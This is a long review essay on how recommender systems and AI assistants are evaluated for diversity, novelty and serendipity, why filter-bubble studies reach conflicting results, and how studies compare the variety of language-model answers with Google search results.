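What is new to a particular person is hard to measure, so researchers often use low popularity as a stand-in, as Kolb, Nalis and Neidhardt explain in *Like a Skilled DJ* (2023), a study with newspaper editors. What is unpopular can differ completely from what is new to that person.

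Suppose 1% of people know a certain claim about rent caps, and nearly all of them are housing economists. The claim's novelty score is 6.6 bits for every reader, but an economist who already knows it learns nothing from it. A tenant who has never followed the debate would find the claim new, along with the common objection that caps discourage building, even though that objection might score only 1 bit.

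Popularity is a fair guide to whether a randomly chosen person knows an item, but recommender systems try to match each item with the people most likely to want it, who are also the most likely to know it already. For example, an obscure film by a user's favourite director gets a high novelty score even though the user has probably seen it.

Even the popularity figure depends on the choice of denominator. Zhou and colleagues use the share of users who have an item, while Liu and colleagues use the item's share of all clicks. If half of all users have clicked on a film, and the average user has clicked on 100 films, the film's novelty is 1 bit by the first method and 7.6 bits by the second.

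Some researchers ask people directly whether they already know an item. Jesse and colleagues had participants mark whether they had seen each film, had only heard of it or had never heard of it, and Castells and Jannach mention a public music dataset that records whether each listener already knew the music. The problem of not knowing what a person already knows applies fully to assistants, although the person's question may give some clues.

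### Serendipity and the user's own surprise

Serendipity is the hardest of these qualities to measure from stored data, because it depends on what a person expected and how she felt when she got something else. Smets and colleagues (2022), whom Kolb and colleagues cite, argue that researchers should treat serendipity as a user's experience rather than an offline statistic. Castells and Jannach report that a large survey of online shoppers by Chen and colleagues (2019) found that serendipity mattered more for satisfaction than diversity or novelty alone.

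*Exploring the Potential of LLMs for Serendipity Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Kang, Zhao and Chen, 2025) compared four offline formulas with people's answers to two surveys. In the shopping survey, 11,383 users of the Chinese platform Taobao each rated how much of a pleasant surprise one recommended item was. The film survey contained 2,150 ratings by 481 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. It had no direct question about serendipity, so the researchers averaged three answers about unexpectedness. The film results are therefore about surprise more than pleasant surprise.

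All four formulas combine a measure of relevance with a measure of difference. The most successful one adds up relevance, diversity, unpopularity and dissimilarity from the user's history, with a fixed weight for each. Another adds a bonus to the predicted rating for items far from the user's usual interests.

Kang and colleagues also asked language models to play the part of the user and predict her rating from 1 to 5. In the basic version, the model received the last ten items in her history and the recommended item. The researchers then gave some models five example ratings, added other data about the user or the item, and averaged the predictions of several models. The table shows the correlation of each method with people's reports, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

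| Method | Shopping | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Weakest formula | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Strongest formula | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4, five examples | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Three models averaged, with extra data | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for. The strongest formula accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in people's reports on films, and the best combination of language models accounts for less than 5%.

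The comparison may somewhat understate how well the formulas work. To match the survey's scale, the researchers rescaled each formula's results so that the lowest value became 1 and the highest became 5, then rounded to whole numbers. A few extreme values could therefore squeeze most items into one or two grades. People's reports are also noisy, so even an ideal measure would not reach 1. But the researchers tried every combination of models and extra data and reported the best, which probably inflates the results in the last row. The models are also old, and newer ones might do better. Still, the formulas would have to improve a great deal before anyone could use them to tell which users had been surprised.

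A formula can have a low average error and still have this weakness. For films, the formula with almost no correlation was off by 1.11 points on average, while the formula with the highest correlation was off by 1.27. A formula can keep its errors small by giving nearly everyone a typical score, but it then doesn't help find the people who were surprised.

Some of the extra data improved the predictions, which may indicate what the formulas lack. On the shopping data, adding each person's score on a curiosity questionnaire raised the correlation for a single model to 0.18. Adding age, gender and broad personality traits made the predictions worse. The item's popularity helped considerably for films but hardly at all for shopping. Kang and colleagues suggest that people take chances on unknown films because a bad choice matters little, whereas a bad purchase costs money.

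Measuring serendipity would be at least as hard for assistants, because the same fact can surprise one reader and be familiar to another. Language models are a natural choice of judge here too, but a model may rate a claim as obvious because it is common in written text, even if the reader has never come across it.

### Testing at a single moment

Most of these scores come from offline evaluation, in which researchers test a system on stored data without showing its suggestions to anyone. The data usually come from a service that already had a recommender, so they partly reflect what the old system showed people. The test also covers only one moment, so it leaves out how a system in use learns from choices that its own suggestions have influenced.

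Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (2026), simulated this loop with eight algorithms and four datasets of films, music and products. In each round, the algorithm suggested thirty items to every simulated user, who picked one at random and rated it around four stars. The algorithm then retrained with the new ratings included. Over the rounds, some algorithms' recommendations became less diverse and shifted toward more popular items. In an earlier simulation of twelve algorithms, which they extended, algorithms with similar accuracy could develop very different biases. Two systems with the same diversity score today could therefore have very different scores later.

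The simulated users are very crude, since they choose blindly and like nearly everything they choose. The simulation can show that the loop can reduce diversity, but not by how much it does so among real people. User behaviour could easily change the result. In one comparison on film data in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025), changing how users behaved affected diversity more than switching recommenders. Such differences also matter in disputes over whether filter bubbles exist.

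A one-off test of an assistant has the same limitation. It typically covers the first answer from one version of the model, so it leaves out follow-up questions, later versions and anything the assistant remembers about the user.

### How finely to divide the categories

*Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* describes two common scores that use a fixed set of categories. One is entropy divided by a normalising factor for each user, and the other is the share of all categories that appear in the user's list. Redrawing the categories can change both scores greatly.

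Using finer categories can reverse which of two lists scores as more diverse. Suppose list X has two films from each of five genres, and list Y has ten dramas. The effective number of genres is 5 for X and 1 for Y. If we split the genres into subgenres, Y's dramas might fall into ten different subgenres while each pair of films in X still shares one. The effective number of subgenres is then 5 for X and 10 for Y. Normalising the entropy would not restore the original order, because it divides the entropy of both lists by the same number when they are for the same user.

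Researchers sometimes choose the level of detail for practical reasons. Dokoupil and colleagues kept only one genre for each book because one of their metrics would otherwise have taken more than a couple of seconds to calculate, too long for a live experiment.

The same reversal can happen with assistants. An answer with five objections to rent caps scores higher on diversity than an answer with one objection and one defence if researchers count arguments, but lower if they count sides of the debate.

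### Why researchers still use them

The main attraction of the metrics is that they are quick and easy to use. A researcher can score a million lists in an afternoon, repeat the test after every change to an algorithm, and compare the results with other people's if everyone uses the same data and formulas. *Informfully Recommenders* (2025), a software framework for such experiments, includes intra-list distance and the Gini coefficient because they are well known and work for many kinds of item. It can also send lists to a mobile app for user studies, so researchers can both calculate diversity and ask people about it.

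Some of the metrics also track satisfaction. Besides the book study by Ziegler and colleagues, Castells and Jannach describe two film studies, from 2013 and 2014, in which people tended to be more satisfied with more diverse lists. In the 2014 study, though, too many unfamiliar films made people less satisfied. For music, Robinson (2021) found that filtering suggestions by genre before diversifying them could make people happier with the list. But users may not always want variety. In *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders*, Sun, Akella and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 MovieLens users. Twelve of the 16 who discussed the matter had felt that their recommendations were too narrow, but six of the ten who expressed a clear attitude were neutral about it. Satisfaction is an even less reliable guide for assistants, because a reader can be pleased with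 an answer that leaves out half the debate.

Several of the failures come from the distance function, which researchers can replace while keeping the formula. Computed recipe diversity began to match people's perceptions when Jesse and colleagues replaced rating vectors with ingredients and directions. *Measuring Human-perceived Similarity in Heterogeneous Collections* (Anderton, Metrikov and colleagues, 2018) describes a more general method, which infers the similarity of every pair of items from a modest number of human judgements about which items are alike. A better distance function would address the mismatch between computed and perceived variety, but it would not show what a user already knows or whether something surprised her.

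The same method could work for the claims in an assistant's answers. Anderton and colleagues allow for people perceiving similarity differently, which would be useful here because a tenant might see "caps discourage building" and "caps lead landlords to skimp on repairs" as the same complaint about landlords, while an economist would probably count two separate effects. Researchers would need judgements from both kinds of reader.

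## Why did filter-bubble studies reach conflicting results?

Researchers measure different things under the name "filter bubble," as they do with "diversity" and "serendipity." *Filter Bubbles in Recommender Systems* (Areeb, Nadeem and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the literature and reported evidence that filter bubbles exist. Bruns (2019) reviewed research on search engines and social media and found little evidence of them. He cited three 2018 studies in which people with different politics or interests got largely overlapping search results. Their conclusions differ partly because the reviews cover different technologies. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a bubble, so the same data can show a bubble under one definition but not another.

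### What counts as a bubble

In 2022, Michiels and colleagues defined a filter bubble fairly strictly, as a decrease over time in the diversity of a user's recommendations. To test for one, a researcher needs repeated records of what a system recommended to the same person. By this definition, a reader is in a bubble if a news site recommended her articles on twenty topics in January and twelve in June, but not if it recommended articles on the same three topics all along, even though those recommendations are much narrower. The definition also leaves out what she reads and what she thinks of it.

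Many studies use other definitions. In *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (2026), Albert, Leysen and colleagues examined 40 empirical studies and found three recurring types. Some studies look for the bubble in the system's output, as Michiels and colleagues did in a later study that compared the topics and political range of recommendations on two news websites. Others look at behaviour, meaning what people click, watch or buy. A third type looks at preferences, and whether people's interests or opinions harden or shift as they use the system. Some studies belong to more than one type. Albert and colleagues chose the 40 studies to cover the range of methods, so the sample doesn't show how common each type is.

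A recommender's output can be narrow even when the user's behaviour or preferences are not. A film service might recommend only thrillers to someone who ignores it and watches whatever her friends suggest. A study of output would find a bubble, but a study of behaviour would not. Or she might follow the recommendations, watch thrillers for a month and end up wanting a comedy.

Some definitions fit none of these types neatly. Bruns suggests that a filter bubble forms when a group of people choose to communicate mainly with each other and exclude outsiders, which could happen without any recommender system. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* measures whether a user could get out. It simulates the same users twice, first seeking out unfamiliar items and then relying on the recommender. It then divides the number of categories the system shows them in the first simulation by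 the number in the second. A lower ratio indicates a worse bubble.

Dividing the number of categories shown to explorers by the number shown to passive users is an attempt to separate confinement by the system from the user's own tastes, since either can lower an ordinary diversity score. But the ratio doesn't measure how much variety anyone gets. A system that shows explorers twelve categories and passive users ten has a ratio of 1.2. One that shows explorers six and passive users three has a ratio of 2, so it counts as less of a bubble even though both groups see fewer categories.

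### Narrower than what?

Even with a clear definition, a researcher has to choose a comparison. Nguyen (2014) describes a test on long-term MovieLens data, in which the researchers used user tags to calculate how similar films were in content. They dropped each user's first 15 ratings and the next three months of ratings, partly because new members often rate films they saw before joining. They divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten, then compared users who had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks with users who had never taken any.

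Nguyen, Hui and colleagues report in their abstract that the range of recommendations narrowed slightly over time. The range of films that people rated also narrowed, but less for people who followed recommendations than for those who ignored them.

So there was a filter bubble as Michiels and colleagues define it, because the recommendations became less diverse. But the data also suggest that people's viewing would have been narrower without the recommender. The evidence for this second claim is weaker, because users chose whether to follow recommendations, and those who did may simply have been more curious about films.

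In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2020), Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar later built a model of user choices that reproduces the MovieLens pattern. Each simulated user chose increasingly similar items even without a recommender. Recommendations reduced this narrowing but also made different users' choices more alike.

### Individuals and the crowd

Field data show the same split between individuals and groups. *Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?* (Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues, 2014) studied a plug-in that suggested songs inside iTunes. It compared 858 people who signed up for the plug-in in March 2007 with 858 similar people who signed up later. For each pair of people within a group, it calculated the distance between their mixes of artists, from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (no artists in common). The average distance fell from 0.9903 to 0.9842 in the first group after it got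 the plug-in, and from 0.9919 to 0.9910 in the other group over the same period.

Recommendations therefore seem to have brought people closer together, contrary to Pariser's fear. How large the effect looks depends on how it is presented. Subtracting the distances from 1 gives similarities, which rose by about 63% in the first group and 11% in the second, but the typical pair still had almost nothing in common.

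Hosanagar and colleagues found that people's music overlapped more for two reasons. People added more music, which created more chances for overlap, and they chose a more similar mix for any given amount. The researchers matched the groups on traits such as music library size but did not assign people to them at random, so some unmeasured difference could explain part of the result.

In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (2019), Lee and Hosanagar analysed a randomised experiment at a large North American retailer with 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. Collaborative filtering made sales more concentrated on popular products than they were without recommendations. But the variety each person bought did not necessarily fall, and could even rise. The recommender led people to products that were new to them, but it led similar people to the same ones. In *Blockbuster Culture's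 Next Rise or Fall* (2009), Fleder and Hosanagar had already shown that both effects could occur together.

Less popular products sold more units but lost market share. Suppose a hit sells 100 copies and a niche title sells 10. If recommendations raise those figures to 150 and 12, the niche title sells 20% more, but its share of sales falls from 9.1% to 7.4%.

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues illustrate how individual and aggregate diversity can move in opposite directions. Four users each stream a different item, A, B, C or D. A recommender then leads all four to stream both A and B. The effective number of items rises from 1 to 2 for each user but falls from 4 to 2 across the group.

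Their own experiment, reported in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), had the opposite result. For two weeks in 2019, Spotify recommended ten podcasts to each of 852,937 users who had never streamed a podcast there. Some got recommendations based on their music listening, and the others got the podcasts most popular among people of their gender, age group and country. Personalised recommendations increased podcast streams by 28.90% but made each person's streams less varied.

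| | Retailer experiment | Spotify experiment |
|---|---|---|
| System tested | Collaborative filtering | Recommendations based on music listening |
| Comparison | No recommendations | Popular podcasts in the user's demographic group |
| What the researchers counted | Individual products | Thirteen podcast categories |
| Individual diversity | Unchanged or higher | 11.51% lower |
| Aggregate diversity | Lower | 5.96% higher |

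Holtz and colleagues suggest that the algorithm, the setting and the diversity measure could all explain the contrast between the Spotify and retailer results. The comparison group probably matters too. Spotify was already steering the comparison users towards the same few podcasts, so almost any personalised system would have spread users across more podcasts. At the retailer, the comparison users got no recommendations and had to find products by other means.

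These experiments also show that it is risky to infer individual diversity from pooled data, which are often all that researchers have. *Measuring Online Filter Bubbles* (Nikolov, Oliveira and colleagues, 2015) analyzed about 106 million clicks from the Indiana University network between 2006 and 2010. It found that people reached a less diverse set of websites from social media than from search engines, even when the number of clicks was equal.

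The click records did not identify users, so Nikolov and colleagues also checked Twitter posts and AOL search logs, where they could distinguish individual users. Individual and collective diversity were strongly correlated in both datasets. This supports their use of pooled data, but the Spotify and retailer experiments show that the two kinds of diversity can move in opposite directions when a recommender changes. The entropy score that Nikolov and colleagues used also measures the diversity of websites rather than viewpoints.

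### One simulation, two verdicts

Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, combined the two kinds of diversity in a single definition. They place every item at a point on a genre scale. Inter-user diversity is the variance of users' average positions, so it measures how far apart people are. Intra-user diversity is the variance of the items that one user consumes, averaged over all users. Then

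filter bubble effect = inter-user diversity / intra-user diversity

homogeneity = 1 / √(inter-user diversity² + intra-user diversity²)

Suppose two people each watch two films, and the scale runs from 0 to 10.

| Positions of the films | Inter-user diversity | Intra-user diversity | Filter bubble effect | Homogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One watches 1 and 3, the other 7 and 9 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.11 |
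| Both watch 1 and 9 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Both watch 4 and 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first pair, the kind of case that worried Pariser, gets a high filter bubble score. The other two pairs both score 0, although the last pair sees a much narrower range of films. Their homogeneity scores differ, even though the people within each of those pairs are equally alike, since they watch exactly the same films. "Homogeneity" here therefore means low aggregate diversity. Anwar and colleagues justify their formula by showing that, across seven recommenders, it has a correlation of 0.93 with the inverse of the spread in everybody's pooled consumption.

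Anwar and colleagues simulated 1,000 users with fixed tastes, who each chose one item in each of 100 rounds. The users had only a rough idea of an item's quality and genre, so they also relied on the recommender. Recommenders based on past consumption drew everyone towards popular items near the middle of the scale. People became more alike, but the range that each person consumed hardly changed. The ratio of differences between people to the range within each person's consumption therefore fell, and Anwar and colleagues concluded that the filter bubble had weakened. According to their paper, Nguyen and colleagues measured how concentrated each person's consumption was. By that measure, the bubble would have stayed about the same.

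The two definitions give opposite results for the same simulated choices when another recommender promotes items far from the middle of the scale. This recommender increased the range that individuals consumed, and it also moved people further apart. The ratio rose, so the filter bubble became stronger by Anwar and colleagues' definition, but it became weaker by the concentration measure because the average person consumed a wider variety.

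### Networks and surveys

How researchers collect data also affects what they find. In *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 129 studies of social media, treating filter bubbles together with echo chambers, in which like-minded people reinforce each other's views. They counted 76 studies that supported the idea, 27 with mixed results and 26 with little or no support.

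Studies of who connects with whom, usually based on platform records, tended to find echo chambers, while surveys that asked about all the media people use tended not to. Terren and Borge's earlier review of 55 studies found a similar divide between behavioural records and self-reports.

Network studies and surveys can both be right about the same person. Someone might repost only people she agrees with and also watch the evening news. A network study would put her in a cluster of like-minded users, while a survey would show that she gets news from several places. Two networks from the same platform can also give different results. In a study of Catalan parliamentarians on Twitter, researchers found separate camps in the parliamentarians' network of relations but not in their retweet network.

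Both methods have biases that could widen the gap between their results. Platform records overrepresent very active and partisan users, who probably have the most one-sided networks. Survey respondents may forget what they saw, or may try to look good by exaggerating how often they read opposing views.

The pattern does not prove that the choice of method caused the difference, because some of the apparent effect of method could be an effect of country. Hartmann and colleagues counted 54 studies from the United States, far more than from any other country, and found more support for echo chambers in American and British studies than in German, French or Dutch ones. Their review is also inconsistent about experiments, reporting in one passage that most of them find echo chambers and in another that they tend to have mixed or less conclusive results. There were only ten experiments, so either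 finding would be weak evidence.

### Changing what people see

To find out whether exposure affects beliefs, researchers have to change what people see and then ask them what they think. In the best-known attempt, a large randomized experiment on Facebook during the 2020 US presidential election, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced how much people saw from like-minded sources. According to Hartmann and colleagues, such content was common on Facebook, but reducing it had no measurable effect on polarization in beliefs or attitudes. Liu and colleagues (2025) likewise found only small effects on attitudes in experiments with YouTube recommendations.

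Some other experiments used bots posing as users, so they could show what a platform recommends but could not detect a change in belief, because bots have no beliefs. Whittaker and colleagues, for example, compared three platforms this way and found that YouTube's recommendations promoted extreme content, while those on Reddit and Gab did not.

An average effect near zero could also hide changes in opposite directions. Hartmann and colleagues cite work by Bail and colleagues suggesting that exposure to opposing opinions can strengthen people's existing views. If half the participants in an experiment became two points more moderate and the other half two points more extreme, the average would stay the same even though everyone had changed.

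### Does exposure matter, or were the treatments too weak?

The simplest explanation for the small effects is that exposure on these platforms doesn't matter much. People's politics may influence their choice of sources more than the reverse. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study by Nordbrandt in which polarization seemed to shape people's use of social media rather than result from it. Bruns cites a long-term American study in which polarization grew more between 1996 and 2016 among the groups least likely to use the internet. This weakens the case against personalised feeds, although the comparison between groups does not rule out an effect on heavy users.

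After the personalised recommendations in the Spotify experiment stopped, people soon went back to listening much as they would have without them. Two weeks of different exposure had changed their behaviour but apparently not their tastes. This result is only suggestive, because podcast categories are very different from political convictions.

If this explanation is right, diversity metrics have a serious problem with criterion validity, however well they measure exposure.

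The other explanation is that the treatments were too weak or too short. Facebook is only one source of political information. Suppose it supplies a fifth of the political information someone sees, and an experiment cuts the like-minded share of her feed from 60% to 40%. The like-minded share of all the political information she sees then falls by only four percentage points. She may also have spent ten years forming her opinions, so a few months of a different feed might not undo them, even if a one-sided feed helped form them.

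Experiments on individuals can also miss effects on a whole population. The usual analysis assumes that treating one person doesn't affect anyone else, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that this assumption often fails in social networks. Suppose a changed feed makes a woman less hostile to the other party, and she starts to post more calmly. Her friends in the comparison group read her posts and calm down a little too. The treatment has affected both groups, so comparing them understates its effect. If a platform changed everyone's feed, politicians and newspapers might also change what they publish. An experiment on a small share of users would not trigger that response.

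The Facebook result is good evidence against a large, quick effect from like-minded content in one feed, but much weaker evidence about effects over ten years or when a platform changes everybody's feed at once. People who favour the second explanation ought to specify how long and how strong a treatment would have to be to show an effect. Otherwise they could dismiss any null result by calling for a longer experiment.

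Polarization scales also don't measure what people know. Someone who learns a new argument and rejects it gets the same score as before. Exposure diversity may well predict that kind of learning better than it predicts whether people change sides.

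## Do AI assistants give narrower answers than a web search?

The experiments on recommenders counted songs, podcasts and products, which are already separate items. Assistants mostly write continuous prose, so researchers have to divide it into countable pieces before they can apply a diversity formula. The largest study to do this found more variety in Google's top results than in the answers of any language model it tested. The study measured output diversity, which is the variety in what a system produces over many samples, and no single reader sees all of it.

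### When the answer is a list

Researchers can score an assistant's list of ten films much as they would score a recommender's. In *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, both now several generations old. For each of 1,398 readers, 1,797 music listeners and 603 film viewers, they told the model to act as a recommender system, gave it the user's favourite items and asked for fifty more. They then scored each user's top ten. The table shows how much of the catalogue appeared in at least one top ten.

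| System | Books | Music | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most popular items for everyone | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Most accurate collaborative filter | 85% | 55% | 40% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 45% | 63% | 30% |
| Random items | 100% | 100% | 95% |

ChatGPT-4 recommended a larger share of the music catalogue than the collaborative filter did, but a smaller share of the other two catalogues. It was far from recommending the same bestsellers to everyone.

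ChatGPT is not confined to a catalogue, and Di Palma and colleagues discarded 2,740 of its book suggestions because they were missing from the dataset. None was in a top ten, so the scores above are unaffected, but the method cannot count suggestions from outside the catalogue towards an assistant's score.

The novelty scores are also hard to interpret, because they count an item only if it is relevant to the user. ChatGPT-4 had the highest novelty for books, but it was also the most accurate. On one of the two novelty scores, the ranking of all fourteen systems matches their accuracy ranking except that two adjacent systems swap places. Random suggestions came last, even though most of them were obscure.

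### Dividing an essay into claims

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) developed a four-step method for measuring diversity in prose. They tested 27 models on 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, marriage, the Falklands War and K-pop, and extracted 70 million claims.

1. They asked each model about each topic in 200 ways, with templates such as "write me an essay about" the topic. Each model answered once from memory and once with retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages on web pages and adds them to the prompt.
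2. Another language model read the answers three sentences at a time and listed the separate claims about the topic.
3. A program put claims with the same meaning into one group. Its test was mutual entailment, which means that each claim must follow from the other.
4. They used the size of each group to calculate the effective number of claims.

The method counts two statements as one claim if each implies the other, as with "Rent caps discourage building" and "developers build less under rent caps". "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989" implies that it fell in 1989, but the reverse is not true, so these count as two claims. Both detail and breadth therefore raise an answer's score.

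A simpler method would group claims by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings and equals 1 if they point in the same direction. Wright and colleagues show that this method risks grouping contradictory claims together. The claim that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory and the claim that he is not have a similarity of 0.94.

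### Making the samples comparable

Comparing the same number of claims from each model understates the differences in variety. Suppose model A can make 100 equally common claims about a topic and model B can make 1,000. If we draw 200 claims at random from each, we should expect about 87 different claims from A and 181 from B. B looks about twice as varied as A, although it is really ten times as varied, because the sample includes most of A's claims but less than a fifth of B's.

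Ecologists have the same problem when they count species, and one solution is to compare samples that are equally complete. They measure completeness by sample coverage, the share of everything the model says that belongs to claims already in the sample. Unlike catalogue coverage, this does not require a list of all possible items. Wright and colleagues estimate it with the formula

coverage = 1 − (*f*₁/*n*) × [(*n* − 1)*f*₁ / ((*n* − 1)*f*₁ + 2*f*₂)]

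where *n* is the total number of claims in the sample, *f*₁ is the number of distinct claims that occur exactly once, and *f*₂ is the number that occur exactly twice. If many claims have turned up only once, there are probably many others that have not turned up at all.

Suppose a sample has 1,000 claims, with 200 that occur once and 100 that occur twice. Then *f*₁/*n* is 0.2, and the part in square brackets is 199,800/200,000, or 0.999. Coverage is 1 − 0.2 × 0.999, which is about 0.80. The model's next claim would have roughly a one in five chance of being new to the sample.

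For each topic, Wright and colleagues found the model with the lowest coverage and randomly removed claims from the other models' samples until their coverage matched it. In the example with models A and B, 200 claims from each model cover 87% of A's output but only 18% of B's. About 20 claims are enough to cover 18% of A's output, and about 18 of them would be different. Comparing B's 181 different claims with A's 18 gives the correct ratio of ten.

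### What the count found

The search baseline was the text of up to forty top Google results for the topic's name. Its average effective number was 3,110 claims, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. Most models had far fewer, with an estimated average of about 940 claims from memory and 1,600 with retrieval.

Search was 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5 (3,110/2,621 = 1.187), which means GPT-5 was about 16% less diverse than search (2,621/3,110 = 0.843). The University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), wrongly describes GPT-5 as 18.7% less varied.

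Diversity rose over time in the Llama, Gemma and OpenAI families, but not in Qwen. GPT-5's effective number was more than five times that of GPT-4o, released a year earlier.

Retrieval helped more for countries whose topics had more varied search results, with a correlation of 0.73. Wright and colleagues ran their searches from the United States, which may partly explain why American topics gained more than most. They also matched claims the models made without retrieval to Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. For five of eight countries, the claims reflected the English articles significantly more than the local ones. The other three showed no significant difference.

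Larger models made less varied claims. Compared with medium-sized models, small ones had about 220 more effective claims and large ones about 190 fewer. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more, which narrows what they write about a topic. But small models also make more mistakes, and the method does not check whether a claim is true, so ten different wrong dates for the same battle would count as ten claims.

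### Two hundred answers against forty pages

The scores measure variety across the whole pool of texts, but hardly anyone asks an assistant about democracy in 200 ways or reads forty web pages about it. A pool can be varied because each text says a lot or because the texts differ from one another, so the scores alone don't show how much variety one reader would see.

Suppose every web page and every AI answer makes thirty equally prominent claims. The pages overlap little and contain 600 different claims in total, while the answers overlap heavily and contain 300. Search would then be twice as diverse by this measure, but someone who read one page would still see thirty claims, the same number as someone who read one answer. Two people who read different pages would have read fewer of the same claims than two people who asked the assistant, but that difference would disappear if most searchers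 opened the same top result.

Wright and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that people would see more diverse information "in aggregate". In the University of Copenhagen press release, Wright goes further, saying that people are largely exposed to the same information over and over. A study of what models produce cannot show that, because it has no data on what people read.

The comparison favours the models in some ways. The models got 200 different prompts, while Google got one plain query per topic, and different queries would have found different pages. The search samples also had much lower coverage than the models'. Wright and colleagues could not add claims to the search samples, so they treat the search score as a minimum.

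Text length probably has the opposite effect. The researchers limited each answer to 2,100 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, because that was about the median length of a web page. But the mean was 12,836 tokens because a few pages were very long. Forty pages of mean length contain about 513,000 tokens, while 200 answers contain at most 420,000. Equalising coverage corrects for the number of claims in a sample, but a very long page may still include details that a short essay would leave out.

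Length could also explain part of the improvement over time. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) found that earlier models wrote shorter answers, and that differences in length largely explained how models ranked on common measures of vocabulary. Newer models may likewise make more claims because they write more. A longer answer does give readers more information, but all of that information may support the same side of a debate.

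### When different wording looks like a different claim

Wright and colleagues compared a language model's judgements with those of human annotators, then had the model check the grouping. The groups scored 4.17 out of 5 for how well their claims belonged together. But about 14% of the leftover claims that resembled a group should have been in it.

Each missed match makes one claim look like two, which can also lower the coverage estimate. In the earlier example, suppose that 28 of the 200 claims that occurred once belonged in large groups. Correcting those matches lowers *f*₁ to 172 and raises estimated coverage from 0.80 to 0.83.

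These errors may be more common with web pages than with model answers, which would bias the comparison in favor of search. Forty web pages have many authors, who phrase the same fact in many ways, while a single model tends to phrase it similarly each time. The program might therefore miss more matches between web pages, and some of the measured variety in search results would only be differences in wording. The published error rates do not separate web pages from model answers, so we can't tell how large this effect is. It might account for much of search's 18.7% lead over GPT-5, but it is much less likely to explain why search scored more than three times as high as the average model working from memory.

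Looser grouping creates the opposite problem. When Wright and colleagues grouped claims by embedding similarity, they missed only 0.4% of the matches, but the score for how well the grouped claims belonged together fell to 3.48.

### How many of the valid answers appear?

A count of claims does not show how many there should be. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, propose comparing a model's answers with a reference distribution, the spread of answers it should give. That distribution is easy to specify for some requests. A model asked to pick random numbers from 1 to 10 should return 7 a tenth of the time, but they report that GPT-4o may return it more than 60% of the time. Nobody knows the right distribution of claims about democracy, and the top search results are only a convenient substitute for it.

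In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) measure how much of a list of valid answers a model covers. They asked ten models for a well-known member of each of six professions, such as a physicist or a poet. Each request came in six formats, including a short story and a quotation, for a total of 36. They used Wikipedia's lists of people in each profession as the reference and had a language model judge any name not on them.

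They also varied how they asked for alternatives. The table shows how many different valid names appeared across all 36 requests, each answered ten times.

| Way of asking | Average for one model | All ten models together |
|---|---|---|
| The same request in ten separate conversations | 54 | 227 |
| Separate conversations, each excluding the names already given | 130 | 275 |
| One conversation, with repeated requests for a different person | 136 | 511 |
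| One request for ten answers | 107 | 345 |

The models could evidently produce many more names than they gave by default, and a user could more than double the number by asking for someone else. The result depends so much on the request that any claim that an assistant can or cannot give varied answers has to take the request into account.

In the table, individual and aggregate diversity again move in opposite directions. Excluding earlier names produced more names from each model than asking for ten at once, but fewer across all the models. Kirsten and colleagues explain that exclusion pushed the different models towards the same less famous people.

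In a second test, the researchers gave the models nine mathematical problems, ten times each, and compared the methods of proof. For the theorem that there are infinitely many prime numbers, the models kept giving Euclid's proof, although mathematicians have published at least 200 others. For another theorem about primes, the Gemini models used induction, while the GPT models tended to derive the result from one of Euler's theorems.

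Together, the ten models named 70 of the 1,077 physicists on Wikipedia's list, or about 6%, and they named Einstein most often. But the percentage depends heavily on the length of the list. The models named more composers (121) than women philosophers (77), yet this was 2% of the 4,983 composers listed and 24% of the 316 women philosophers. A list that left out obscure physicists would have produced a much higher percentage.

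The study has no human comparison either. If we asked a thousand people to name a famous physicist, many would probably say Einstein too. Concentration within the answers is better evidence of narrowness than the 6%. For example, all 100 of Llama 4's short articles about a physicist were about Stephen Hawking.

Changes in style affect this approach less. Kirsten and colleagues raised Gemini 3's temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random. The titles and prose of its pieces about a chemist changed, but in the examples the researchers give, the chemist was still Antoine Lavoisier. A measure of wording would have recorded more variety.

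Invalid answers may partly explain why small models sometimes look more varied, since they could inflate a model's score in a study that doesn't check for them. Qwen 2.5, the smallest model in the test, gave many invalid answers, such as naming Aristotle as a woman philosopher. When the researchers kept excluding the names it had already given, 71% of the names it produced were invalid. However, Qwen 2.5 also gave the most valid names under ordinary questioning, 85 compared with 34 for Gemini 3, so errors cannot be the whole explanation.

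### Similar answers, more varied claims

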